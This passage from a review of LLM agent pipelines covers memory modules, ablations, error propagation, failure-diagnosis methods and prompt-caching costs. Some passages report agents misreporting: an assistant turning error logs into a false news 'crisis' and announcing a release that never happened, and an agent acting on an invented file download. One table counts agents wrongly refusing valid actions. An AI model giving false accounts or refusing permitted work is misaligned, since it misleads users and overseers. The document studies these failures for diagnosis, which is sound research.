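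Chen and colleagues' explanation is that planners make better use of distilled experience than of raw logs. They illustrate it with two moments from Plan-and-Solve runs. In one, the agent uses the basic memory and has four minutes to complete an order. It works out that the ride to the restaurant takes 3.7 minutes and sets off, overlooking the further 3.9 minutes it needs to reach the customer. In the other, the agent uses SimpleMem, a memory of short summaries, and its scooter has 2% battery left. It plans a stop at a charging station 15 metres away, works out how long to charge, and calculates that it can deliver in 11.7 minutes when it has 16 left.

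The two situations are different, so the second agent may have had an easier calculation. The basic memory also repeated the full instructions and the map with every remembered step, so this repetition, rather than the lack of distilled lessons, may have caused the planner's trouble. Testing a raw log without the repeated text would distinguish these two explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not report such a test.

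Their results with other base models are a bigger problem for this explanation. These are the changes in hourly profit when MemoryBank replaces the basic memory:

| Reasoning method | GPT-5 mini | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +22.13 | +16.13 | −5.15 |
| Plan-and-Solve | +20.60 | +15.31 | −5.22 |
| Chain of thought | – | +16.09 | +6.86 |
| Debate | – | +7.61 | +2.96 |

With Qwen3.5-27B, chain of thought gained as much as the two methods that supposedly suit MemoryBank best, and with Qwen3.5-9B it gained while they lost. Debate, in which three copies of the model argue over each action, depended less on the memory than ReAct or Plan-and-Solve did. With GPT-5 mini, it scored at least 16.63 with every memory tested, perhaps because one copy can catch what another has missed. In one case, two copies proposed requesting a list of orders that the agent had just seen, but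 dropped the idea after the third argued against it.

The effect of adding memory therefore depends on the base model at least as much as on the reasoning method. With ReAct, MemoryBank also raised GPT-5's score from 30.39 to 44.47 and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 31.53 to 22.75. These results make it hard to accept Chen and colleagues' description of such a memory as the safest default.

The paper's appendix table for GPT-5 mini lists a profit of 12.64 for ReAct with the basic memory and 7.49 with MemoryBank, the reverse of the main result. All 12 profits in that table match those for Qwen3.5-9B to the cent, so the reversal is almost certainly due to a copying error. The GPT-5 mini figures in the main text are averages of three runs, and the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

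With GPT-5 mini, the reflection method Self-Refine raised profit most for weak combinations of reasoning and memory, and less for strong ones. Some of this pattern would appear even without Self-Refine, because a combination that scored low through bad luck tends to score higher on the next trial. With ReAct and the basic memory, Self-Refine helped in four of seven set-ups using models of 9 billion parameters or more, but it cut Gemini 3 Flash's profit from 31.53 to 15.87. Reflexion, another reflection method, helped in all seven set-ups.

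In one case, a critique helped the agent recover from repeated errors. The agent had collected two orders but kept issuing invalid commands to pack them into its heated and cooled compartments. The first critique approved another command that failed. The second recommended looking inside the bag, after which the agent packed one order at a time and resumed the delivery.

Memory can help in one environment and hurt in another. Mao and colleagues estimate that an ALFRED chore takes about 12 actions, far fewer than a long delivery shift, so a good memory helps less there. With Qwen3.5-27B and chain of thought, MemoryBank raised profit on DeliveryBench from 25.62 to 41.71 but cut the number of MiniGrid puzzles solved from five to two. With Plan-and-Solve instead of chain of thought, it cut the number from five to one.

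With GPT-5 mini, the best combination in MiniGrid was debate with the basic memory, which solved six of the ten puzzles. The best in RoboTHOR was ReAct with Reflexion, which found four of the ten objects but solved only one MiniGrid puzzle. A single task changes the score by ten percentage points on these tests, so the exact rankings mean little. The ALFRED figures are even less reliable, because ReAct with the basic memory completes one chore out of seven in one table and has a 40% success rate in another.

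Chen and colleagues also sorted the agents' failures by cause. Missing or misunderstood history accounted for 54% of failures in ALFRED and 42% in MiniGrid. In one ALFRED run, the agent had to put two pillows on a sofa. After placing the first, it mistook that pillow for the second and repeatedly picked it up and put it back.

On DeliveryBench, however, only 11% of failures involved history. Poor strategy (27%), badly specified commands (23%) and numerical mistakes (21%) were all more common. If MemoryBank helped there, it probably did so more by supplying rules of thumb than by tracking the situation. For example, after one delivery left the scooter with 12% battery, the memory stored a rule against accepting long orders without 300 metres of spare range. The agent then recharged before taking another order.

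More computation did not reliably increase profit. With GPT-5 and the basic memory, debate earned about as much as ReAct (31.12 against 30.39), but its model calls cost 2.6 times as much. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a memory that maintains a short list of useful rules, raised ReAct's profit to 53.17 at almost no extra cost because its prompts were about half as long, but it more than doubled the agent's thinking time.

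### Adding a scaffold after training

Training can also change which modules help. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on DeliveryBench by reinforcement learning, using the change in earnings as the reward. In one version, the model acted without summaries of its history. In the other, it summarised the history after every eight actions and based its later decisions on the summary. They then put both models, and the untrained one, into the same scaffolds and measured hourly profit:

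| Scaffold | Trained with summaries | Trained without summaries | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic memory only | 5.48 | 5.80 | −3.07 |
| ReAct, basic memory | 5.83 | 5.62 | 0.00 |
| ReAct, OpenClaw memory | 6.57 | 4.79 | 3.36 |
| ReAct, MemoryBank | 7.07 | 4.03 | 2.90 |
| ReAct, Dynamic Cheatsheet | 8.27 | 5.02 | −2.89 |
| Debate, basic memory | 6.56 | 7.87 | −3.20 |

Both kinds of training helped about equally when the scaffold was simple. With ReAct, all three richer memories slightly lowered the profit of the model trained without summaries but raised that of the model trained with them. The gap was largest with Dynamic Cheatsheet, where the model trained without summaries made a profit of 5.02 and the model trained with them made 8.27.

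Chen and colleagues infer that designers should train a model inside the scaffold it will later use. A model trained on one kind of prompt may use unfamiliar notes poorly, much as Plan-and-Act's trained actor did badly with plans from an untrained planner. The results point in the same direction for three memories, which supports this inference, but the differences are only a few dollars an hour and Chen and colleagues don't report how much they vary between runs. Debate is an exception, because it was also absent from training but raised the profit of the model trained without summaries from 5.80 to 7.87. A more direct test would train one model with Dynamic Cheatsheet and another with MemoryBank, then swap the memories.

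### What M-Plan's ablation can and can't show

*M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the more usual kind of ablation. Its planner writes milestones for a task, and an "Insighter" adds advice. A "Hinter" suggests a correction only when the agent repeats itself or attempts an invalid action. After each task, an "Optimizer" tidies the milestones, advice and record of actions before they enter long-term memory. The agent retrieves similar cases from this memory.

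The ablation uses Qwen3-32B on a set of text puzzles, such as mixing cocktails and stacking blocks, that share the name PDDL with the planning language. Each figure is the average of three runs:

| Version | Tasks solved | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.8% | – |
| Without Optimizer | 47.8% | 5.0 |
| Without Insighter | 48.3% | 4.5 |
| Without retrieval | 42.5% | 10.3 |
| Without Hinter | 41.1% | 11.7 |

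Removing each tested component lowered performance, which is good evidence that each is useful in the finished system. The drops add up to 31.5 points, but that total counts some of the benefit twice. The Optimizer's work reaches later prompts only through retrieval, so switching off retrieval also makes the Optimizer useless. Its 5.0 points are probably part of retrieval's 10.3. Removing two components together would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues never did so. They also never removed the planner.

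The large drop without the Hinter fits the ScienceWorld results, where much of the benefit seems to have come from blocking invalid actions. It also fits Wen and colleagues' ALFWorld agent, which gained more from its rule checker than from progress guidance. A designer could try such a component first, since the environment's response shows when an action has failed. But the Hinter's prompt includes the milestones and the advice, so its 11.7-point contribution may depend on them. Testing an agent with the Hinter but no planner would show whether it does.

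## How do errors pass from stage to stage, and can the faulty stage be found?

An error passes from one stage to another when a later prompt includes a wrong answer as if it were a fact. Many of these errors do no lasting harm, because the agent repairs them or never relies on them. A pipeline's stored answers make a failed run easier to inspect, but the error that caused the failure is still hard to find. When one research team tested automatic methods for finding it on 869 failed runs, the best method identified the step where it occurred about a third of the time.

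### Nine stages that are each right 98% of the time

If nine stages are each right 98% of the time, only 83% of passes are free of errors, assuming that errors are independent and there are no checks. If a check after every stage repaired half of that stage's errors, each stage would effectively be right 99% of the time, and 91% of passes would be free of errors. Over 20 passes, the agent would avoid errors altogether in 16% of runs with the checks and 3% without them.

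The benefit disappears if the check also spoils a few correct answers. If it repairs half the errors but turns 1% of the right answers into wrong ones, each stage is right

$$0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.02 \times 0.5 = 98.02\%$$

of the time, almost exactly where it started. Right answers are so much more common than wrong ones that a small rate of false alarms can cancel a high rate of repair.

Errors at different stages are rarely independent in practice, because the same base model often answers every prompt. If all nine stages went wrong in the same 2% of passes, the other 98% would be error-free. Correlated errors can make an error-free pass more likely, but they also make checks less useful, because a check based on the same misunderstanding will probably approve the result.

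One error can also make the next more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests this on a task that needs no planning, in which the model looks up numbers and keeps a running total. Accuracy on the 100th turn fell as the experiment raised the share of wrong answers in the model's history, and larger models were just as vulnerable. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect disappears when models reason before answering. For models that don't, keeping old answers out of later prompts can limit it. Models can also make the opposite mistake and contradict their earlier answers, as GPT-4 did in SPRING's flat list.

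The calculation also treats every error as fatal, which is far too pessimistic. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had annotators mark the errors in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381 errors, or 7.6 per run, and one error in each run decided the outcome. Of the other 331, the agents later repaired 205, while 104 persisted to the end and 22 went uncorrected but did no harm. In one harmless case, the agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision depended on the number.

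About 60% of the errors were repaired or harmless. That share could be higher across all runs, since Qi and colleagues looked only at runs that failed. If it were also 60% in the nine-stage pipeline, 93% of passes would contain no harmful error.

An error is easier to repair when its effects show in the environment. AgentKit's Crafter agent inferred that one piece of wood was not enough for a table when no table appeared. Longer tasks give an agent more chances both to make such mistakes and to notice them. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and found that failures compound nonlinearly with task length and that extra scaffolding does not consistently make agents more reliable. A constant, independent error rate would also produce nonlinear growth in failures, so that growth doesn't prove that errors cause further errors.

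### How a wrong answer reaches the action

A summary can omit information that no later stage checks for. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that work with medical records, using a tool that returns only part of a patient's record by default. An agent that doesn't notice the cut-off treats the partial record as complete and bases its next steps on it. Later stages that read only the agent's summary would have no sign that anything was missing.

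A model can also invent a result. In one run analysed in *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), the coordinating agent wrongly believed that another agent had downloaded a PDF and planned its next steps around the missing file. The plan was reasonable given that belief, so a check that compared the plan only with the agent's stated beliefs would have missed the error.

Other information is correct when one stage writes it but wrong by the time a later stage reads it. Song and colleagues found that agents managing files sometimes lost track of which folder they were in and ran commands in the wrong one. This caused three of GPT-4.1's 13 failures on file tasks. They reduced these errors from three to one by having the environment confirm the agent's location after each move. A gate that skips the planner can cause the same kind of error by leaving the actor with an outdated plan.

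Sometimes the plan is right and the action ignores it. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an agent wrote that it would call a search agent with a detailed task, but its code printed the task on the screen instead. The thought and the code were part of the same answer, so a mismatch can arise even without a boundary between stages. *TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) lists action–plan failures as one of the main categories in about 10,000 runs with seven models. A separate action stage adds another opportunity for this error unless the pipeline's code compares the action with the plan.

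A wrong diagnosis can lead the agent to try the wrong fix. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) consider an agent whose calls to an outside service keep failing. If the agent is ignoring the error message, it needs a better rule for retries. If the request is valid but the service has changed, the designer must update the connection. Both cases look like repeated failed calls, so a reflection stage that sees only the list of actions can't distinguish them.

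Some format errors stop the program, which makes them easy to notice, but others pass through it. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a program that read a model's answer by line number, taking the title from one line and the next field from the line below. When the model left out a line, every later field moved up one line, and users received messages with a row of separator characters as the title. Reading fields by name, as AgentKit does, avoids this error.

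Loops often begin when an action leaves the next prompt almost unchanged, so the model gives almost the same answer. Storing the failed attempt can break the loop if the next stage reads it. A loop can also come from the code that decides when to stop. Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, note that execution loops often occur with an incorrect stopping condition. Such a loop can continue even if every answer from the model is sensible.

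A false fact in long-term memory can last longer than any of these errors. For example, the knowledge base of AgentKit's Crafter agent lists a stone pickaxe as requiring three stones, when it requires only one. This error entered the knowledge base despite the prompt's rule against guessing.

The agent might never correct the wrong entry, because it counts as an answer and can stop the agent from listing the question as unknown again. Further play doesn't expose the error either, because a player with three stones can make the pickaxe and has only wasted time collecting more than it needs. Too low a number would cause a visible failure, as with the table.

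Wu and colleagues point out the mistake about the stones. They do not flag another entry, which gives the general "Do" command for making a wooden sword, although the manual lists a separate command for that.

### What went wrong in 142 failed runs

Song and colleagues studied failures on five kinds of task: airline bookings, shop orders, files, customer records and medical records. They divided each task into subtasks and labelled each failed run by the first subtask that went wrong, ignoring mistakes that the agent corrected without affecting the result. The 142 runs came from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3.

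They then changed the environments and left the agents alone. Tools now reported how much of a record the agent had retrieved, for example, or returned products already sorted by price. These are the numbers of failures for GPT-4.1 on 150 tasks:

| Cause of failure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed necessary information or lost track of its position | 16 | 3 |
| Misused a tool's output | 14 | 6 |
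| Broke a rule of the task or wrongly refused a valid action | 4 | 4 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 7 | 11 |
| Ran out of turns or tokens | 12 | 8 |
| **Total** | **53** | **32** |

The counts are more reliable than some of the percentages in the paper's text. The text attributes 88% of GPT-4.1's shop failures to misused information and 45% to running out of turns or tokens, which adds up to more than 100%.

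Failures to follow instructions rose from 7 to 11 because some runs now got far enough to make that mistake. On the medical tasks, all ten failures to find information disappeared, but four runs now exceeded the token limit. Fixing a stage blamed for ten failures may therefore add fewer than ten successes.

Song and colleagues designed the changes after studying failures on these same tasks. Averaged over the three models, success rose by 11.8 percentage points on those tasks and by 7.0 points on tasks they had set aside.

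The study also supports using narrow prompts. Some agents had collected the right numbers but miscalculated their average. When Song and colleagues gave the model only those numbers, it consistently got the answer right. A separate calculation stage could have the same benefit if an earlier stage selects the right numbers, though ordinary code would be safer still.

The most common failure differs by environment. Missing information was the main cause of failure in the medical tasks, while running out of turns or tokens caused five of the six failures with customer records. AgentSpec's failure analysis also found that the main causes depended on the environment.

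### Wrong answers that look right

Shah and colleagues collected 13,602 bug reports and fixes from 40 open-source agent projects and analysed a sample of 385. They identified 34 types of fault. The most common root cause, at 28%, was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the data another expected.

They also surveyed 145 developers, most of whom said that the list covered the faults they had encountered. Some suggested adding semantic failures, in which an answer has a valid form but the wrong meaning. Such an answer can spread through a pipeline without raising an error. Bug reports probably miss many of these failures, because someone has to notice a wrong answer before reporting it.

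Li and colleagues found a contrast that fits this explanation. Their 1,196 failures from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs, mostly involved execution, tools and infrastructure, while their 397 from research papers more often involved planning and reasoning. They caution that the difference may reflect which problems each source makes visible, not how often each problem occurs.

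*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) looks for failures that standard checks miss. It confirms 170 in 1,030 runs from seven agent frameworks on security-focused programming tasks. Some began when one stage left out a security measure and later stages carried the omission forward.

Wu's study covers eight weeks in which a working personal assistant ran about 40 scheduled jobs. It documents 22 incidents in which something failed but the automatic checks reported no problem. In four of them, the system turned an error or misleading information into a plausible but false message.

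The clearest example began with one malformed character in a nightly job that used a language model to collect points of interest from about 290 notes:

1. The character cut a request short, and the server returned an error message.
2. The logging code wrote this message to the same output channel as the job's results, so the program stored it as a result.
3. A later prompt had the model find connections among the results. The model interpreted the error messages as news and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", referring to a company that hosts AI models.
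4. The assistant sent the analysis to the user as part of a routine digest.

No crisis had occurred. The most important fix was a small change that sent log messages to a separate channel. Better writing instructions in the last prompt would not have removed the false input, and a more fluent model might have made the story more convincing.

Accurate information can cause the same problem if its purpose is unclear. In another incident, the model received a list of research papers closely related to the user's project, inferred that the project had launched, and announced a release that had never happened. A label saying where the list came from and why it was in the prompt might have prevented this.

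The incidents went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. People found about 70% of them by reading the assistant's messages, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks. Wu included only failures that the tests had missed, so this doesn't show that the tests were useless. Wu also studied only one system, as its owner, and classified the incidents with help from Claude, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere.

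Wu also reviewed 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them, but checks added afterwards would at least partly block a recurrence in 13 cases. This suggests turning each diagnosed pipeline error into a test, but not relying on those tests to catch new kinds of error.

### The first error and the one that decided the outcome

Suppose a shopping agent fails to buy waterproof sneakers in an invented run:

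| Pass | What happens | Role in the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The search query leaves out "waterproof" | First error |
| 3 | The agent searches again with the missing word | Repair |
| 5 | The summary describes a suede shoe as waterproof, although the page does not | Deciding error |
| 7 | The agent buys the shoe | First visible sign of failure |

The stage that wrote the summary needs fixing. Someone who reads the run from the beginning may blame the search query, but the agent had already repaired it. Someone who starts from the failed purchase may blame the action stage, though buying the shoe was sensible if the summary was right.

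Qi and colleagues define a deciding error as a step where a correct action would have turned failure into success, if the earlier steps stayed the same and the rest of the run had no mistakes. They look for the earliest such step. Under a literal reading, the search query could count as the deciding error, since a run with a correct query and no later mistakes would also succeed. In practice, their annotators excluded mistakes that the agent had repaired. Barke and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by looking for the first failure that the agent did not recover from.

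The definition used can change which step is labelled as the failure. Barke and colleagues re-examined a run from Who&When, an earlier collection of failed runs by groups of agents. The original label marked a step that the group had recovered from by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path.

Automatic methods can also identify a late symptom as the cause. In the run with the missing PDF, a safety filter blocked the agent at step 51, and the agent then gave an unsupported final answer. AgentRx, the diagnostic system built by Barke and colleagues, identified the filter as the cause, but the deciding error was the agent's earlier false belief that the PDF had been downloaded.

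Any classification based only on where a problem appears may miss its source, because one faulty step can set off others. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, has categories for repeated steps and for actions that do not match the agent's reasoning. These categories help describe a failed run, but the component with the symptom may not be the one that needs repair.

### Do stored answers make the fault easy to find?

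Wu and colleagues claim that a designer using AgentKit can "pin-point the error-causing subtask" by reading each stage's output. That would work for the shopping run, where the summary contradicts the page, but they did not test how often it works on real failures. Longer runs are also much harder to read. If all 27 published prompts of the Crafter agent ran in each of 200 passes, the designer would have 5,400 answers to read.

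*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) divides agent debugging into recording runs, finding the cause of a failure and turning the diagnosis into a fix. A staged pipeline clearly helps with recording. The evidence on finding the cause comes mostly from other kinds of agent.

The faulty stage in a pipeline may be easier to identify than the exact step where it failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises results on Who&When, a dataset that includes failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automatic method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but the exact step in only 14.2%. A later method reached 36.2% for the step. A pipeline stage is roughly comparable to an agent in these systems. However, there are fewer agents than steps to choose from, so a lucky guess is more likely for the agent.

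*AgentDebug* comes closest to testing whether the faulty stage can be found. Its taxonomy assigns errors to memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. Its benchmark has 200 annotated failures: 100 from ALFWorld, 50 from WebShop and 50 from GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools. The AgentDebug system looks for the root cause of a failure and writes feedback for another attempt.

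On this benchmark, it identified the step with 17% higher accuracy than the strongest baseline, and with 24% higher accuracy when every part of the diagnosis had to be right. The feedback raised task success by a relative 26%. The paper also describes a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on about 2,000 diagnosed runs, that detected errors better than GPT-4.1.

Three other projects approach the problem differently:

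| Project | Annotated runs | What a method has to find |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIL | 148 | The location and type of every error |
| AgentRx | 170 | The first unrecoverable failure and its type |
| TRAJDEBUG | 486 | The earliest error responsible for the final failure |

TRAIL's runs contain 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per run. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model that Deshpande and colleagues tested, had a joint accuracy of 11% in identifying the errors' location and type. The score is low both because the task is hard and because the models are weak. The runs contain more errors than usual because the team gave the programming agent restrictive instructions to provoke mistakes.

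AgentRx turns the task's rules and the tools' descriptions into checks and applies them at every step. A language model then uses the list of violations to select the deciding step. In one run, a shop assistant said 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a check that counted the options in the tool's response and found that the assistant's number was wrong.

These checks helped most when runs were long and had clear rules. On retail tasks, with a median of 36 steps, AgentRx reached 42.7% step accuracy, compared with 29.9% for a model that only read the run. On cloud-service incidents, with a median of three steps, the figures were 82.5% and 80.2%. Barke and colleagues tried several set-ups, and these figures come from the best one for each kind of task, so they may be slightly optimistic.

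TRAJDEBUG first looks for contradictions between a step and the task, the history, the environment's response or the step itself, and it must quote both sides of each one. It then groups repeated signs of the same error and checks whether the agent repaired it. A repaired error remains a candidate only if the repair took more than half of the run. In the shopping example, TRAJDEBUG would discard the search query as a candidate and keep the false summary.

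Qi and colleagues ran the methods on the same failures with the same model, Qwen3-235B. They used AgentDebug's benchmark, Who&When and their own runs, which come from simulated customer service and long programming tasks. These are the percentages of runs in which each method picked the exact step:

| Method | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop | Customer service | Programming | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
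| One prompt | 9.0 | 33.3 | 18.0 | 42.8 | 17.4 | 25.7 |
| AgentDebug | 21.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 10.5 | 23.7 |
| AgentRx | 8.0 | 26.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 5.8 | 23.1 |
| TRAJDEBUG | 26.0 | 38.8 | 26.0 | 52.8 | 24.4 | 34.1 |

AgentDebug beat a single prompt on all three parts of its own benchmark but did worse on the other tasks. A taxonomy of modules may not transfer well to failures it was not designed for. AgentRx also did worse than the single prompt on average, although it was built around a slightly different definition of the deciding error. These comparisons all come from TRAJDEBUG, so an independent test would be useful.

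Every method struggled with long runs. The programming runs averaged about 120 steps, and TRAJDEBUG found the deciding step in fewer than a quarter of them. People also found these runs harder to judge. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for customer service and 0.67 for programming. When two people independently assigned the failures in Li and colleagues' collection to a workflow stage, their agreement was 0.69 for the GitHub failures and 0.61 for those from papers. Sometimes it isn't clear from the record which stage was at fault.

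TRAJDEBUG is also a staged pipeline, and it can lose information in the same way as the agents it diagnoses. It normally keeps nearby steps in detail and summarises distant ones. When Qi and colleagues cut off long histories instead, its accuracy on customer service fell from 52.8% to 20.0%, less than half the accuracy of a single prompt.

### From a diagnosis to a successful run

An agent can benefit from feedback even if the diagnosis is imprecise. Qi and colleagues had GLM-5.1 attempt 264 customer-service and programming tasks, then retry the ones it had failed. Their percentages correspond to these totals:

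| Feedback before the retry | Tasks solved in total | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt only) | 207 | – |
| General reflection | 227 | 20 |
| Diagnosis from one prompt | 231 | 24 |
| Diagnosis from TRAJDEBUG | 235 | 28 |

TRAJDEBUG recovered only four more tasks than the single diagnostic prompt. Some of the 28 recoveries would probably have happened without any feedback, since Bai and colleagues found that plain retries can solve many failed tasks. Qi and colleagues did not include a plain retry.

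The other experiment avoids this problem by applying lessons from failures to different tasks. Out of 176 new tasks, the agent solved 138 without lessons and 148 with TRAJDEBUG's. It solved 140 with lessons from either general reflection or the single diagnostic prompt. The gain is small, but it is better evidence that an accurate diagnosis can teach an agent something it can reuse.

The code in a staged pipeline can replace a single stored answer and rerun the later stages, a practical advantage that these comparisons do not measure. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, a method that tests suspected causes in a similar way, by changing an intermediate state and checking whether the failure disappears. In the shopping run, a designer could correct the false summary at pass 5 and leave everything before it unchanged. If the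 agent then rejects the suede shoe, the summary was at fault, but if it still buys the shoe, the action stage has a problem of its own.

This test is easiest within one pass, because the environment hasn't changed yet. To test the effect on a whole run, the designer has to reset the environment to the same state, which may be simple in a game but impossible on a live website. The model's answers can also vary between runs, so one successful rerun is weak evidence. Comparing several reruns that use the original summary with several that use the corrected one would show whether the correction made the difference.

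## What do the extra stages cost in computing and design work?

A pipeline with nine stages can cost about ten times as much per action as one short prompt, because the model processes much of the same text again at every stage. Reusing the processed text, skipping stages and using cheaper models for simple stages can cut this cost by more than half. Design work is harder to reduce. Software can rewrite a pipeline's prompts, search for a better arrangement of stages or train one of the stages, but all of these methods need many scored attempts at the task.

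### The tokens behind one action

Suppose a pipeline has nine stages, and each stage's prompt contains a 2,000-token game manual, a 300-token observation and 300 tokens of earlier answers. One action then takes 9 × 2,600 = 23,400 input tokens, while a single prompt with the manual and the observation takes 2,300. The manual accounts for 18,000 of the pipeline's tokens because the model reads it nine times, while the earlier answers account for only 2,700.

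In November 2026, OpenAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol. At those prices, a 300-step game costs $18.09 with nine stages per step and $1.83 with one prompt per step, assuming each stage or prompt produces 150 output tokens.

### Reusing the start of a prompt

Prompt caching reduces the cost of processing the same text repeatedly. The provider can save the internal state that a model calculates for each token and reuse it when a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens. According to OpenAI, the shared start must be at least 1,024 tokens on its recent models. Saving it costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and each later use costs 0.1 times that price, or 0.05 times on some models, including GPT-6.2 Sol. At the 0.1 rate, processing the same text ten times costs 2.15 times its normal price instead of 10 times.

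In the nine-stage example, the manual should come first, then the observation, then whatever is specific to the stage. After the opening step of the game, the manual is already in the cache. The first stage reads it from there and saves the new observation, and the other eight stages reuse both. At GPT-6.2 Sol's rates, the nine calls cost as much as

$$(0.05 \times 2{,}000 + 1.25 \times 300 + 300) + 8 \times (0.05 \times 2{,}300 + 300) = 4{,}095$$

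ordinary input tokens. These are the costs of a 300-step game, leaving out the half a cent or so for saving the manual:

| | Nine stages | One short call | One call that writes as much as nine stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per action | 23,400 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Output tokens per action | 1,350 | 150 | 1,350 |
| Cost without caching | $18.09 | $1.83 | $5.43 |
| Cost with caching | $6.51 | $0.69 | $4.29 |

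Caching cuts the pipeline's cost by almost two-thirds, but it also makes the short call cheaper, so the pipeline still costs more than nine times as much. If the single prompt lets the model reason at length, the last column is a fairer comparison. There, the pipeline costs only about 1.5 times as much, because most of the remaining cost is for output.

These savings depend on the order of text in the prompt. AgentKit and SPRING both put a stage's own question at the end of its prompt, which suits caching. If each prompt opened with a different role, such as "You are the planner", the match would fail before it reached the manual. Tool definitions come before the designer's instructions, so giving each stage its own tools also breaks the match. OpenAI recommends sending the same tool list with every request and restricting which tools the model may call. A stage that runs on a different model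 can't use the saved state.

Caching also weakens the argument that summaries save money. A ReAct agent adds new text to the end of its history, so it can reuse everything before that. An agent that keeps summaries of its last 25 steps drops the oldest one at every step, so its history changes from the first token and can't be reused. At the 0.05 rate, rereading 10,000 tokens of unchanged history costs as much as 500 new tokens, which is half the cost of a 1,000-token summary that changes every time. The summary may still make relevant information easier for the model to use.

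In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured the savings from caching on agents that answer research questions by searching the web. With 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions, caching cut the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving came from caching the instructions, so a pipeline with short instructions would save less.

Caching can also fail without anyone noticing. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examines 120 caching faults that developers fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 108 cases, the fault raised no error because the model processed the whole prompt again. One agent rebuilt its instructions in a different form on every turn, which raised its cost by about 75%. Another program put the exact time at the start of its prompt, so no two prompts began alike. Its developer fixed this by giving only the date.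 A step counter at the top of a pipeline's prompts would cause the same problem.

### How long the agent takes to act

Making nine calls in a row also takes time. Stages that don't depend on each other can run at the same time, so the shortest possible wait is the total time of the slowest chain of dependent stages. In AgentKit's WebShop agent, the click depends on four of the six stages: `obs`, `task_filter`, `actor_sketch` and `action`. If every call takes three seconds, the agent can click after 12 seconds instead of 18. One summary stage can run alongside `actor_sketch`, and the other can run while the website loads the next page.

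SPRING would gain less from running calls in parallel. Judging by the wording of its questions, the model could list the visible objects while it identifies the last action, then check the objects' requirements while it judges whether that action succeeded. The other five questions seem to have to be answered one at a time, so the nine calls would still take seven rounds.

Running stages in parallel doesn't save tokens, and it can interfere with caching because calls that start together can't reuse text that none of them has saved yet. OpenAI lets developers avoid this by saving the start of a prompt in advance. It also warns that above 15 requests a minute, some requests may go to a machine that doesn't hold the saved text. Even nine stages that run one after another, at three seconds each, make requests at a rate of 20 a minute.

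Caching speeds up only the reading of the prompt. In Lumer and colleagues' experiments, each model's best caching setting shortened the wait before the answer began by 6% to 31%. Caching everything, including search results that would never recur, made GPT-4o take 8.8% longer to start answering.

Token counts can be a poor guide to waiting time. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) covers agents for industrial maintenance. Its multi-agent runs used about a quarter fewer tokens than its single-agent runs on sensor data, but took about 50% longer. The tasks were different, so coordination may not explain all of the extra time.

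Reusing plans from earlier tasks can save time. In *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025), it cut total running time by 27% on one workload, and finding and storing the plans accounted for about 1% of the cost.

### What the Crafter agents cost

The early pipelines were expensive. SPRING made nine calls per step, or up to 4,500 in a 500-step game. At about $0.06 per call, Wu and colleagues put the cost at under $270 per game at October 2023 prices. A more typical game of 300 steps would have cost about $162. The invented nine-stage game above has the same number of calls and costs $18 without caching, though its prompts may differ in length.

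In their later work on AgentKit, Wu and colleagues list these costs at March 2024 prices:

| Agent | Base model | Cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompt | GPT-4-turbo | $20 | 3.9 |
| SPRING | GPT-4-turbo | $85 | 7.1 |
| AgentKit | GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo | $138 | 12.8 |
| SPRING | GPT-4 | $243 (estimate) | 12.3 |

The AgentKit paper describes AgentKit as 45% cheaper than SPRING on GPT-4, though the paper's figures give 43%. SPRING's $243 cost on GPT-4 is an estimate based on the number of tokens it used with GPT-4-turbo. SPRING played much better with GPT-4, so it may have survived longer and used more tokens. AgentKit was 62% more expensive than SPRING on GPT-4-turbo.

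When AgentKit's gate keeps the old plan, the agent skips the planner and the knowledge base, which saves more than a third of the tokens in that pass. The actor can also repeat an action without calling the model again, which cuts the cost by a third on average. If the gate kept the old plan in half of the passes, it would save about a sixth of the tokens overall. Both methods together would save about 44%, because the second saving applies only to what remains after the first. Repeating an action is risky because the agent can't react if a zombie appears halfway through.

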